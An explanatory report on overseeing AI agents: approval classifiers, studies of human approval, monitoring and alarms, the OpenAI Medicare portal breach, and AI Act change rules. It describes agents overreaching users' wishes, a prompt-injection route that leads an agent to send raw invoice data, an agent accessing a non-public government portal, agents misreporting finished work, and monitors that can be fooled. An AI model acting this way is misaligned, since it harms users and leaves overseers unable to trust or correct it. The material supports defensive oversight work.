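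A fast filter screens each action that the standard rules have not already allowed, and it is set to err towards blocking. Any action it flags goes to a slower check that reasons through the case. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%.

The slower check also let some dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the two checks together missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite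 the project's shared history.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get dangerous actions past a later version of the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content that an agent reads.

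Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode's safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves must have provided almost all the protection, so the test is not strong evidence for the classifier.

In its engineering article, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It kept this advice in August and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans, so many more people will soon rely on the classifier for work other than programming.

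### Asking every time, letting a model choose, or setting rules

Programmers' approval decisions may be a poor guide to how other staff would handle such requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

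One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In a second, an AI model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model selects | Own rules |
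|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model selection, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

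The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. No task required private information, but only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for it. They could not have known it would be unnecessary, because they set their rules before they saw the day's actions.

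Selection by the model is more relevant to the design of an approval process. The model sent participants all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary ones, and participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the software had blocked every action the model selected, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions.

The experiment was short and had no real consequences. "Overreach" also includes harmless actions, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group who saw the request allowed. Yan initially assigned participants at random but later added 19 people to the group with rules. The result was similar when those 19 were excluded. Participants in all three groups reported feeling equally in control, so a company cannot judge an approval process by asking staff whether they feel in control.

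### Requests that show the consequences

A person can also read a request carefully and still be unable to tell what approving it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused access to files or had flaws that made misuse possible. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do, with some reports in both groups.

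In one report, an agent asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it would have allowed any code in the script to run. Of the cases where the report showed whether the user could recover the files or data, 40% ended in permanent loss.

Incident reports like these cannot show how often human approval prevents damage, but they do show two ways it fails. Some users approve everything, and others cannot see what a command does. Fewer requests might help users who approve everything, but would not help those who cannot see what they are approving.

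Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary copy, so that the user can review the changes together at the end instead of approving each command. Their file system still requires the user's approval before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The method works for files because software can hold back the changes until the user has reviewed them, which is not possible once an email has been sent or a payment completed.

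Sometimes an action is harmful because of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

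They tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
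| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but stated, for example, that the attachment came from the raw invoice data. After adjustment, this screen reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts this way may not help.

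People also took longer to decide when they had better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the last screen. The extra time might be acceptable for a handful of requests a day, but not for hundreds.

The results look much better for human approval than Anthropic's do:

| Test | Bad requests each person saw | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |
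| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The tests differ in their tasks, participants and definition of a bad request, so the table cannot show why the rates differ. The figures of 60% and 76% are probably optimistic for ordinary work, where nearly every request is legitimate. People who have just rejected two suspicious requests are likely to examine the next one closely, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when bad requests are rare.

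### Whether more requests can reduce safety

If reviewers' attention wears out, sending them more actions for approval could let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model. The study involved no real reviewers, so its results show what follows from the model's assumptions, not how people behave.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 requests, the chance is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

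Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 100, the model predicts that the reviewer will catch 5.2 of the dangerous ones. If a rule instead selects 25 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all eight. The narrower rule therefore prevents more harm, even though two dangerous actions are never reviewed.

In Turan's simulation with 125 coding actions, a reviewer of the same capacity did best when the rule sent 64% of actions for approval, but 42% of dangerous actions still got through. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% got through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones.

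Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. Anthropic's test supports the assumption that people catch less as requests accumulate, but not the assumption that they catch everything at first. At the catch rates from that test (about 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards), the reviewer in the example would catch about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions when seeing everything and 1.4 with the narrower rule. Sending fewer requests still helps slightly, but more than eight of the ten would get through either way.

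### Whether a person should decide

Supporters of human approval can point to irreversible actions and to accountability. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer's records, an approval step is the last chance to prevent the loss. A named approver can explain the decision afterwards, and may also know things that no automated check has access to, such as a dispute with a supplier that the purchasing manager heard about on the phone.

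The AI Act partly reflects this view. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but the Act does not generally require them to approve each action. The Decoder reports that Anthropic opposes laws that would require such approval, arguing that it creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but its own test and Yan's experiment both support it.

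Accountability is also a weaker reason to require human approval if the approver cannot make a real decision. Someone who must approve 400 refunds a day alongside other work will take the blame for a bad one without much chance to stop it. The organisation could instead hold a manager responsible for the rule that lets refunds run automatically, since the manager has the time and information to decide on it.

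In the available tests, automated checks are more consistent than people. They do not get tired, and they can examine every action of a system that works too fast for human approval. But they also repeat their mistakes consistently, so an attacker who finds a way past a widely used classifier may be able to use it against many companies. A classifier built on the same supplier's models as the agent may also miss the same problems as the agent, although the tests above do not measure how often this happens.

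The evidence clearly favours automated checks for frequent actions, but there is much less evidence on rare and serious ones. None of these studies tested a professional with relevant knowledge, enough time and only a few decisions to make, although human approval is most likely to work under those conditions. The main reasons to have a person approve rare and serious actions are accountability and outside knowledge.

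### Reserving people for plans and high-impact actions

One compromise is to have people approve an agent's plan and a few high-impact actions, and leave everything else to software. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions, so they evidently read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design or a simpler solution, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

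Approving a plan also does not control what the agent does next. In the invoice example, the user would have approved a plan to send summary totals to the auditor, and the agent would still have tried to send the raw data. Software therefore has to enforce the plan's limits through the agent's permissions, and ask the user for approval again if the agent tries to exceed them.

Yan's experiment tested whether people block more overreach when a model selects which actions need their approval. Selection cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, and those 10 still included every case of overreach, but people blocked no more of it than when they reviewed every action. The session was probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so reducing requests might help more over a full working day. Still, a company cannot assume that people will make better decisions just because it asks them less often.

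Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and send people only the rest, with a statement of what evidence is missing. In a separate test of their monitor, without human reviewers, one agent caused a harmful effect in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without the monitor. The agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The monitor needs complete records of the agent's actions, and it blocked much more legitimate work when some were missing.

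Software that flags dangerous actions can leave a person far fewer actions to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous, and the software works as well as Anthropic's classifier did in its earlier tests. It would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The person would then review 48 actions instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The other two dangerous actions would run without review, so the most serious actions should go to a person even if the software does not flag them.

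Deciding which actions are serious enough takes judgement. Turan had an AI model label the 125 coding actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "cautious" one considered 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. Human experts might disagree less or more, but an organisation should settle such differences before the agent starts work. The purchasing agent's rules might look like this:

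| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check stock levels | Runs automatically | It changes nothing |
| Order up to €1,000 from an approved supplier | Automated check, within the daily cap | Frequent, with a limited loss |
| Order between €1,000 and €5,000 | Buyer | Rare enough to read properly |
| Ask for a new supplier to be added | Purchasing manager | It opens a new route for payments |
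| Delete order records | Nobody: the agent may never do it | Its task does not require it |

If an agent never needs to take an action, banning that action protects the company better than requiring approval, which a tired person might give. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion completely, perhaps because many ordinary tasks involve deleting something.

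A request should also count as refused if nobody answers it in time. Otherwise, an order that reaches the buyer at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go through without anyone looking at it. The buyer should not personally benefit from the order either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation, as well as rotating people between tasks before they tire. It also suggests watching for approvals that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when requests become more complex.

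These signs are indirect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the organisation plants wrong proposals among the real ones and blocks them before they can take effect. The paper argues that if people approve proposals without really checking them, the agent has more autonomy than the organisation's policy states.

The retailer could plant 20 wrong orders over a few months, such as orders for overstocked goods. If the buyers caught only six, their true detection rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the retailer should not rely on the buyers. It should improve what the screen shows and test again. Until the results are better, it should treat the agent as if nobody approved its orders, and lower the €5,000 limit to an amount it can afford to lose.

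## Monitoring systems in use

Some faulty actions will get past permissions, caps and approval, and the loss they cause depends on how soon someone notices. If the online shop cut its detection time from 40 minutes to 10, the most it could lose through its refund agent would fall from €270,000 to €90,000. Monitoring means recording what a system does, checking the records for signs of a fault, and alerting someone who can act. The AI Act will require some monitoring for high-risk systems, but it is just as necessary for a refund agent.

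### What to record

Suppose a customer asks the bank's refund agent about a €35 fee. A useful record of the case has five parts:

| Part | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and the account data the agent read | Hidden instructions, or wrong data |
| Tool call | "Refund €35", with the card number and time | A wrong amount or recipient |
| Permission used | The agent's service account and its €50 limit | Access the agent should not have |
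| Result | €35 credited in the card ledger | A refund that failed or went through twice |
| Complaint | A message nine days later about the same fee | A fault that looked normal in the other records |

The record should also show which versions of the model and its instructions were in use, so that staff can tell whether a problem began when either one changed.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and logging every change to its identity and privileges. They warn that tools may operate outside the monitored part of the system. If a bank's refund tool did so, the agent's log could show that the agent called the tool but not that the tool credited the wrong card. The bank would have to check the card ledger to see where the money went.

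An agent's own summary of its work is an even weaker record. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. He advises companies to check the agent's claims against system-level logs that the agent cannot alter.

Complaints arrive late, but they can reveal what an agent failed to do. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, a review of issued refunds will miss the error, but the customer may complain. However, people complain only if they know something went wrong, and rejected job applicants usually don't. For decisions like that, someone has to check a sample of the refusals.

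### Setting an alarm

Some actions should raise an alarm without any statistical analysis. The refund agent has no reason to change its own permissions or delete a log, so a single attempt should alert somebody. The same applies when an agent that schedules flights tries to order computers, an example Jared Phipps of the AI governance company JetStream gives in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*.

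Other actions are suspicious only in unusual numbers, so the deployer needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. Suppose the agent makes an average of 16 refunds an hour. The number varies by chance, and the bank has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. The table assumes that customers write in independently and at a steady rate, and that a fault raises the average to 24:

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Average time to notice the fault |
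|---|---|---|
| 24 refunds in an hour | Almost one a day | About 2 hours |
| 29 refunds in an hour | One every 19 days | Between 5 and 6 hours |

A higher threshold means fewer alerts for staff to handle, but the fault goes undetected for several more hours. Real demand also rises and falls during the day, so the bank should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

An alarm needs to go to someone who is on duty and knows what they may do without asking. At the bank, the monitoring software might automatically hold a single suspicious refund, while the person on duty could lower the agent's cap or pause the agent. If that person has to find a manager first, stopping the agent takes longer when the manager is away. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest going further and having software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves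 unexpectedly. This is faster, but a false alarm then interrupts the work.

Many companies seem unsure how quickly they could judge the damage done by a rogue AI agent. In a WanAware survey reported by IT Brew, nine in ten of the IT leaders questioned were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but just 26% expected to be able to gauge the impact of such agents within minutes. The respondents were judging their own abilities, and WanAware sells monitoring software, so the true position could be better or worse.

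### Faults in single actions

Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day, including messages and account look-ups, and 20 of them are faulty. The bank could have someone review a random 2%, or 200 actions. Each faulty action has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 20 is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The review therefore finds at least one faulty action on about 33% of days. On average, it finds two of the 100 faulty actions the agent makes every five days.

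Now suppose the bank uses an alarm that catches 90% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Each day it produces:

- 20 × 0.90 = 18 true alarms
- 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

Only about 15% of the alarms are true, even though the alarm is triggered by only 1% of sound actions. Sound actions outnumber faulty ones 499 to 1, so even this small error rate produces most of the alarms.

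The alarm is still a much better use of staff time. If a review takes four minutes, the comparison looks like this:

| | Random 2% | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to review each day | 200 | 118 |
| Staff time | 13 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 52 minutes |
| Faulty actions found | 0.4 on average | 18 |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see, which is an optimistic assumption given how many bad requests people approved in the tests of human approval.

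Reviewing the alarms takes nearly eight hours a day, including weekends, so the bank needs about 55 hours of review a week, or one and a half full-time staff before holidays and illness. If it employs one reviewer from Monday to Friday, 236 alarms are waiting on Monday morning, and clearing them takes about two working days. A bank that cannot pay for more reviewers should improve the alarm or reduce what the agent does. Cutting the rate of wrongly flagged actions from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 28 alarms a day, 10 of them false, which one person could review in under two hours.

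The share of alarms that are true also falls as the agent makes fewer errors. If the bank fixes most of the problems and only two actions a day are faulty, the same alarm goes off about 102 times a day, and fewer than two of those alarms are true. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 50 cases in a row may well stop looking closely.

Sampling is more useful if the bank focuses it on the riskiest actions. Suppose half the faulty actions are among the agent's 400 daily refunds. If the reviewer spends the same effort checking 200 of those refunds, they find an average of five faulty actions a day instead of 0.4. The bank should still check a small random sample of all other actions, because it may be wrong about where the faults are.

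That random sample should include actions the alarm did not flag, but it may reveal little about how many faults the alarm misses. If a reviewer checks 50 unflagged actions a day for 30 days and finds no faults in all 1,500, the alarm could still be missing about 20 faulty actions a day at the usual 95% confidence level. The bank therefore could not tell whether the alarm catches 90% of faults or only half.

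Planting known faults is a quicker way to test the alarm, as it is with human approvers. If the bank plants 100 faulty actions in a test copy of the system and the alarm catches 90, the alarm's true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, so someone other than the alarm's builders should choose them.

### Slow decline

A system can also get gradually worse without any single action looking strange. This can happen when customers or data change, or when the provider updates the model. An alarm that compares today's results with last week's may never sound, because the results worsen only slightly each week. The bank should also compare results with those from a fixed period, such as the month after it approved the system.

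A drop in performance takes longer to detect when the outcome is rarer. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to flag scans that show a collapsed lung, so that a doctor reads them first. The hospital sees ten such scans a month. The system used to catch 90% of them but now catches 80%, so on average it misses two a month instead of one.

Two misses in a month would be weak evidence that the system has changed. A system that still catches 90% will miss two or more of ten scans in about 26% of months. The hospital may need a year or more of results to be reasonably sure of a change. To know which scans the system missed, it also needs doctors to read every scan and record what they find.

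A provider that collects results from 20 such hospitals would see about 40 misses a month instead of 20, enough to raise suspicion quickly. This is a good argument for the AI Act's requirement that providers gather performance data from deployers. But pooled results can hide a problem at one hospital, for instance if it buys a new scanner that the system handles badly. The hospital therefore also has to watch its own inputs, because it can notice changes in them long before it has enough results to reveal the problem.

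Monitoring can also miss problems if it tracks the wrong measure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise the time a system is running. The agent might disable security updates because they require a restart. Running time would improve, but the system would become easier to attack. If the bank tracks how fast the refund agent closes cases, it should also track how many customers write again about the same problem.

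### Unusual patterns across systems

Sometimes each system behaves normally but the combination is unusual. In one afternoon, a bank's credit system might raise a customer's limit, its refund agent might return three of their fees, and its collections agent might postpone a payment they owe. Each decision is within its limits, but together they could mean that someone has taken over the account or that all three systems have read the same wrong figure.

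To notice this, the bank has to combine the records, with the same customer number and accurate times in each. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a single audit log for exchanges between agents. They also advise using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

Setting an alarm for every unusual combination would also multiply false alarms. If each pair of systems wrongly triggers an alarm on 1% of days, staff get about two false alarms a day with twenty systems and about 50 with a hundred. A deployer can keep the number down by watching the routes to serious harm it has already identified, such as the one from a forged invoice to a payment. It should also watch a few overall totals, such as how much money its systems commit in an hour or how many messages its agents exchange. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026,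 for example, each agent exchanged few messages and only the total stood out.

### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An incident that began a few weeks earlier shows how large the gap between recording and detection can be. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

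Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
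| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed individuals' Medicare information.

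The agent got into the portal 88 days before Services Australia took it offline. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it by email. Services Australia took the last five or so, because nobody read the email for almost 36 hours and staff then had to confirm the problem.

OpenAI had records of the access from the start, since it was able to find it later. But it found the incident only because it reviewed earlier training and testing after the attack on Hugging Face. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". He thinks monitoring should be judged by whether a company would catch such an incident, and that having a dashboard and a system full of logs isn't enough.

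A better alarm could have shortened the first 54 days but not the following 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

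OpenAI's first email was also incomplete. In it, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement quoted by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Even with incomplete details, an early warning marked as preliminary would have let the agency close the portal weeks sooner, and OpenAI could have corrected it afterwards.

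The delay is weak evidence of how long ordinary deployers take to notice faults, because it is one case in an unusual setting. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A retailer with one purchasing agent has far fewer records and a much clearer idea of what the agent should be doing, but it also has fewer specialists and may never carry out such a review.

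Services Australia is probably the better comparison for most organisations. It did not run the agent, but an outsider had to tell it that something was wrong, and the message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A deployer can easily be in the same position if its supplier, a customer or another company notices a fault first. Deployers should give these parties an address that is read promptly by someone who can reach whoever is on duty for the system.

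### Whether the logs are too large to review

People often object that nobody can read everything an agent does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners accept that logs are a problem, because agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of data, much of it repetitive or irrelevant. Agents can also work faster than people can follow.

Storage is the smaller part of the problem. If a basic record of each action takes up 20 kilobytes, 10,000 actions a day come to about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If the bank also keeps everything the model read and wrote, at 2 megabytes per action, it needs about 7.3 terabytes a year, which a bank can still store but is too much for a person to read.

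Software therefore has to do most of the reading. OpenAI has used an AI model to review its internal coding agents since before the Medicare incident. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model examines the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the system has reviewed tens of millions of sessions and flags problems within 30 minutes. It also found every incident that staff had reported, as well as unreported ones.

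That makes the objection about size much weaker, although the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of its system. The system found every incident that staff reported, but there may be others that both missed. A check after the session also can't prevent the action it finds, so a thirty-minute delay matters more for a payment than for a mistaken code change.

A monitor also cannot detect activity it does not cover. OpenAI announced its system for standard internal deployments of coding agents, but the Medicare access happened during training and evaluation, so the system may not have covered it. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR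 finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. An ordinary deployer can measure its coverage by comparing the agents in its monitoring system with those in its register and the accounts active on its network.

Automated reading of logs and model reasoning may become less reliable. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates AI systems for safety, told IT Brew that attackers can target the monitors themselves by exploiting how they interpret logs. Researchers also worry that future models might stop reasoning in ordinary language, which would leave monitors much less to read. Many deployers already see little or none of the reasoning produced by their supplier's model. Alarms based on tool calls and results are safer when reasoning is hidden, since a €35 refund appears in the ledger however the model arrived at it.

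The Medicare case is a strong argument against saving space by keeping full records only of flagged actions and deleting the rest after a few days. OpenAI found the incident almost two months later among runs that had not led to any action at the time, and could not have found it without the records. A reasonable compromise is to keep basic records of every action for a long time and the full text for a few months. The AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is a useful starting point for other systems too.

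### Whether monitoring intrudes on staff and customers

The more a deployer records, the more it learns about people. Customers tell the refund agent that they have lost their job or are ill. A programmer's sessions with a coding agent show what they didn't know, how long each task took and when they stopped for lunch. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise monitoring users' prompts as well as tool calls and reasoning, so following their advice in full means collecting much of this personal information. They also warn that the sensitive data gathered in agentic systems attract attackers, and a large log adds to that risk.

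This objection is much stronger against monitoring what people write than against monitoring what the agent does. The bank must record a €35 refund in its accounts anyway, and it can set alarms on amounts, recipients, permissions and totals without reading messages. It needs the text only to investigate a flagged case or check a sample, and it can restrict access to a few reviewers and record what each of them opens.

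Replacing names with codes also helps, as long as someone can reverse the code when a complaint arrives. The messages are still not anonymous, because one about a rare illness in a small town may identify its writer. If an outside company runs the monitoring, the bank also sends its customers' messages to another organisation, which customers may not expect. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity consultant interviewed by ITPro, raises the same concern about sending confidential data to AI tool suppliers.

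For employees, the main danger is that managers use monitoring records for other purposes. They could, for example, use a log kept to catch faulty agents to rank programmers by speed. Some monitoring has to observe people. When a retailer plants wrong orders among a buyer's approval requests, it tests the buyer as much as the process. The retailer could report those results for the team as a whole and rule out using them in appraisals. It should tell staff about the tests in advance, but not which orders are planted. Staff who expect to be punished for what the logs show have a good reason to use AI tools that the company doesn't know about and so can't monitor.

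Collecting less data can also make faults harder to detect. To find out whether a credit system has become worse for older customers, a bank needs to know which customers are older. If it deletes ages to protect customers' privacy from its own reviewers, it may leave those customers exposed to a fault the reviewers can't detect. It could instead keep broad age groups in a separate file and use them only for this comparison.

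## Releasing changes and renewing approval

Monitoring can show that a system has changed, but by then customers have already dealt with the changed version. A deployer can catch many changes earlier by controlling how they are released and by giving each approval an end date.

### How an approved system becomes a different one

An organisation approves a system as it is on a particular day. The bank's refund agent could change in at least five ways after that:

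| Change | Example | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The agent accepts weaker reasons for a refund | The supplier, which may not tell the bank |
| A team adds a tool | The agent can now change customers' addresses | The administrator who grants the access |
| Volume grows | Refunds rise from 120 to 400 a day | Whoever pays the usage bill |
| Users change | The bank opens the agent to business customers | Customer service staff, through unfamiliar complaints |
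| Another system relies on the output | The fraud system treats customers with recent refunds as trustworthy | The fraud system's owner |

Most of these people have no reason to ask whether the bank's approval still holds. For example, someone in finance who sees a higher usage bill may conclude that the agent is popular.

When a supplier changes an AI system, the effect on other systems that use its output is probably the easiest to miss. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery and another supplier's system monitors patients on the ward afterwards. To reduce false alarms, the ward system waits for a larger deterioration before it alerts staff about patients with low scores. The supplier of the risk score then retrains its model on newer data, and the scores become more accurate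 for elderly patients. But the ward system's supplier validated it with the old scores, so it may now work less well even though it hasn't changed.

Neither supplier is likely to see the whole problem. The hospital could find it by retesting the ward system whenever the risk score changes, provided its register shows that the ward system depends on the score.

### When a change requires a new assessment

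The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system is on the market or in service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

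If the supplier makes a change that requires a new conformity assessment, it has to arrange that assessment. If the deployer makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on that duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

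Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these probably amount to a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether the retailer makes one if it merely extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's own settings. Even a supplier's switch to a new underlying model might not count, depending on what the original assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

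Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance are not substantial modifications. Learning during use is not one either, if the provider set its limits in the initial assessment and documented them. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under the guide, the provider does not have to repeat tests on unaffected parts, even after a substantial modification.

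Nannini and colleagues regard an agent's choice among documented tools as normal operation if the provider tested for it. If an agent retrains itself on users' data, they think this may count as a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it. They find gradual drift the hardest case, for example when an agent builds up memory over many sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools. The Blue Guide's test was written for separate updates rather than changes that accumulate without a release.

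The legal test also leaves out some of the changes in the table above. It does not cover a tripling of the refund agent's volume, or the fraud system starting to rely on the agent, because neither change modifies the agent. Most of the deployer's other systems are not high-risk, so the test does not apply to them. A supplier whose older system is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly also has a reason to describe every update as minor.

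The rules for general-purpose models leave a similar gap. A company can modify such a model without becoming the provider of a new one, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission's guidelines do not specify who must then make sure the modified model complies, so the documentation may describe a model the deployer no longer uses.

### Planning changes in advance

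The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal way of handling expected changes to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

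A change plan for software that detects collapsed lungs might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 90% of cases in a fixed test. It would not allow the manufacturer to make the software detect a second disease.

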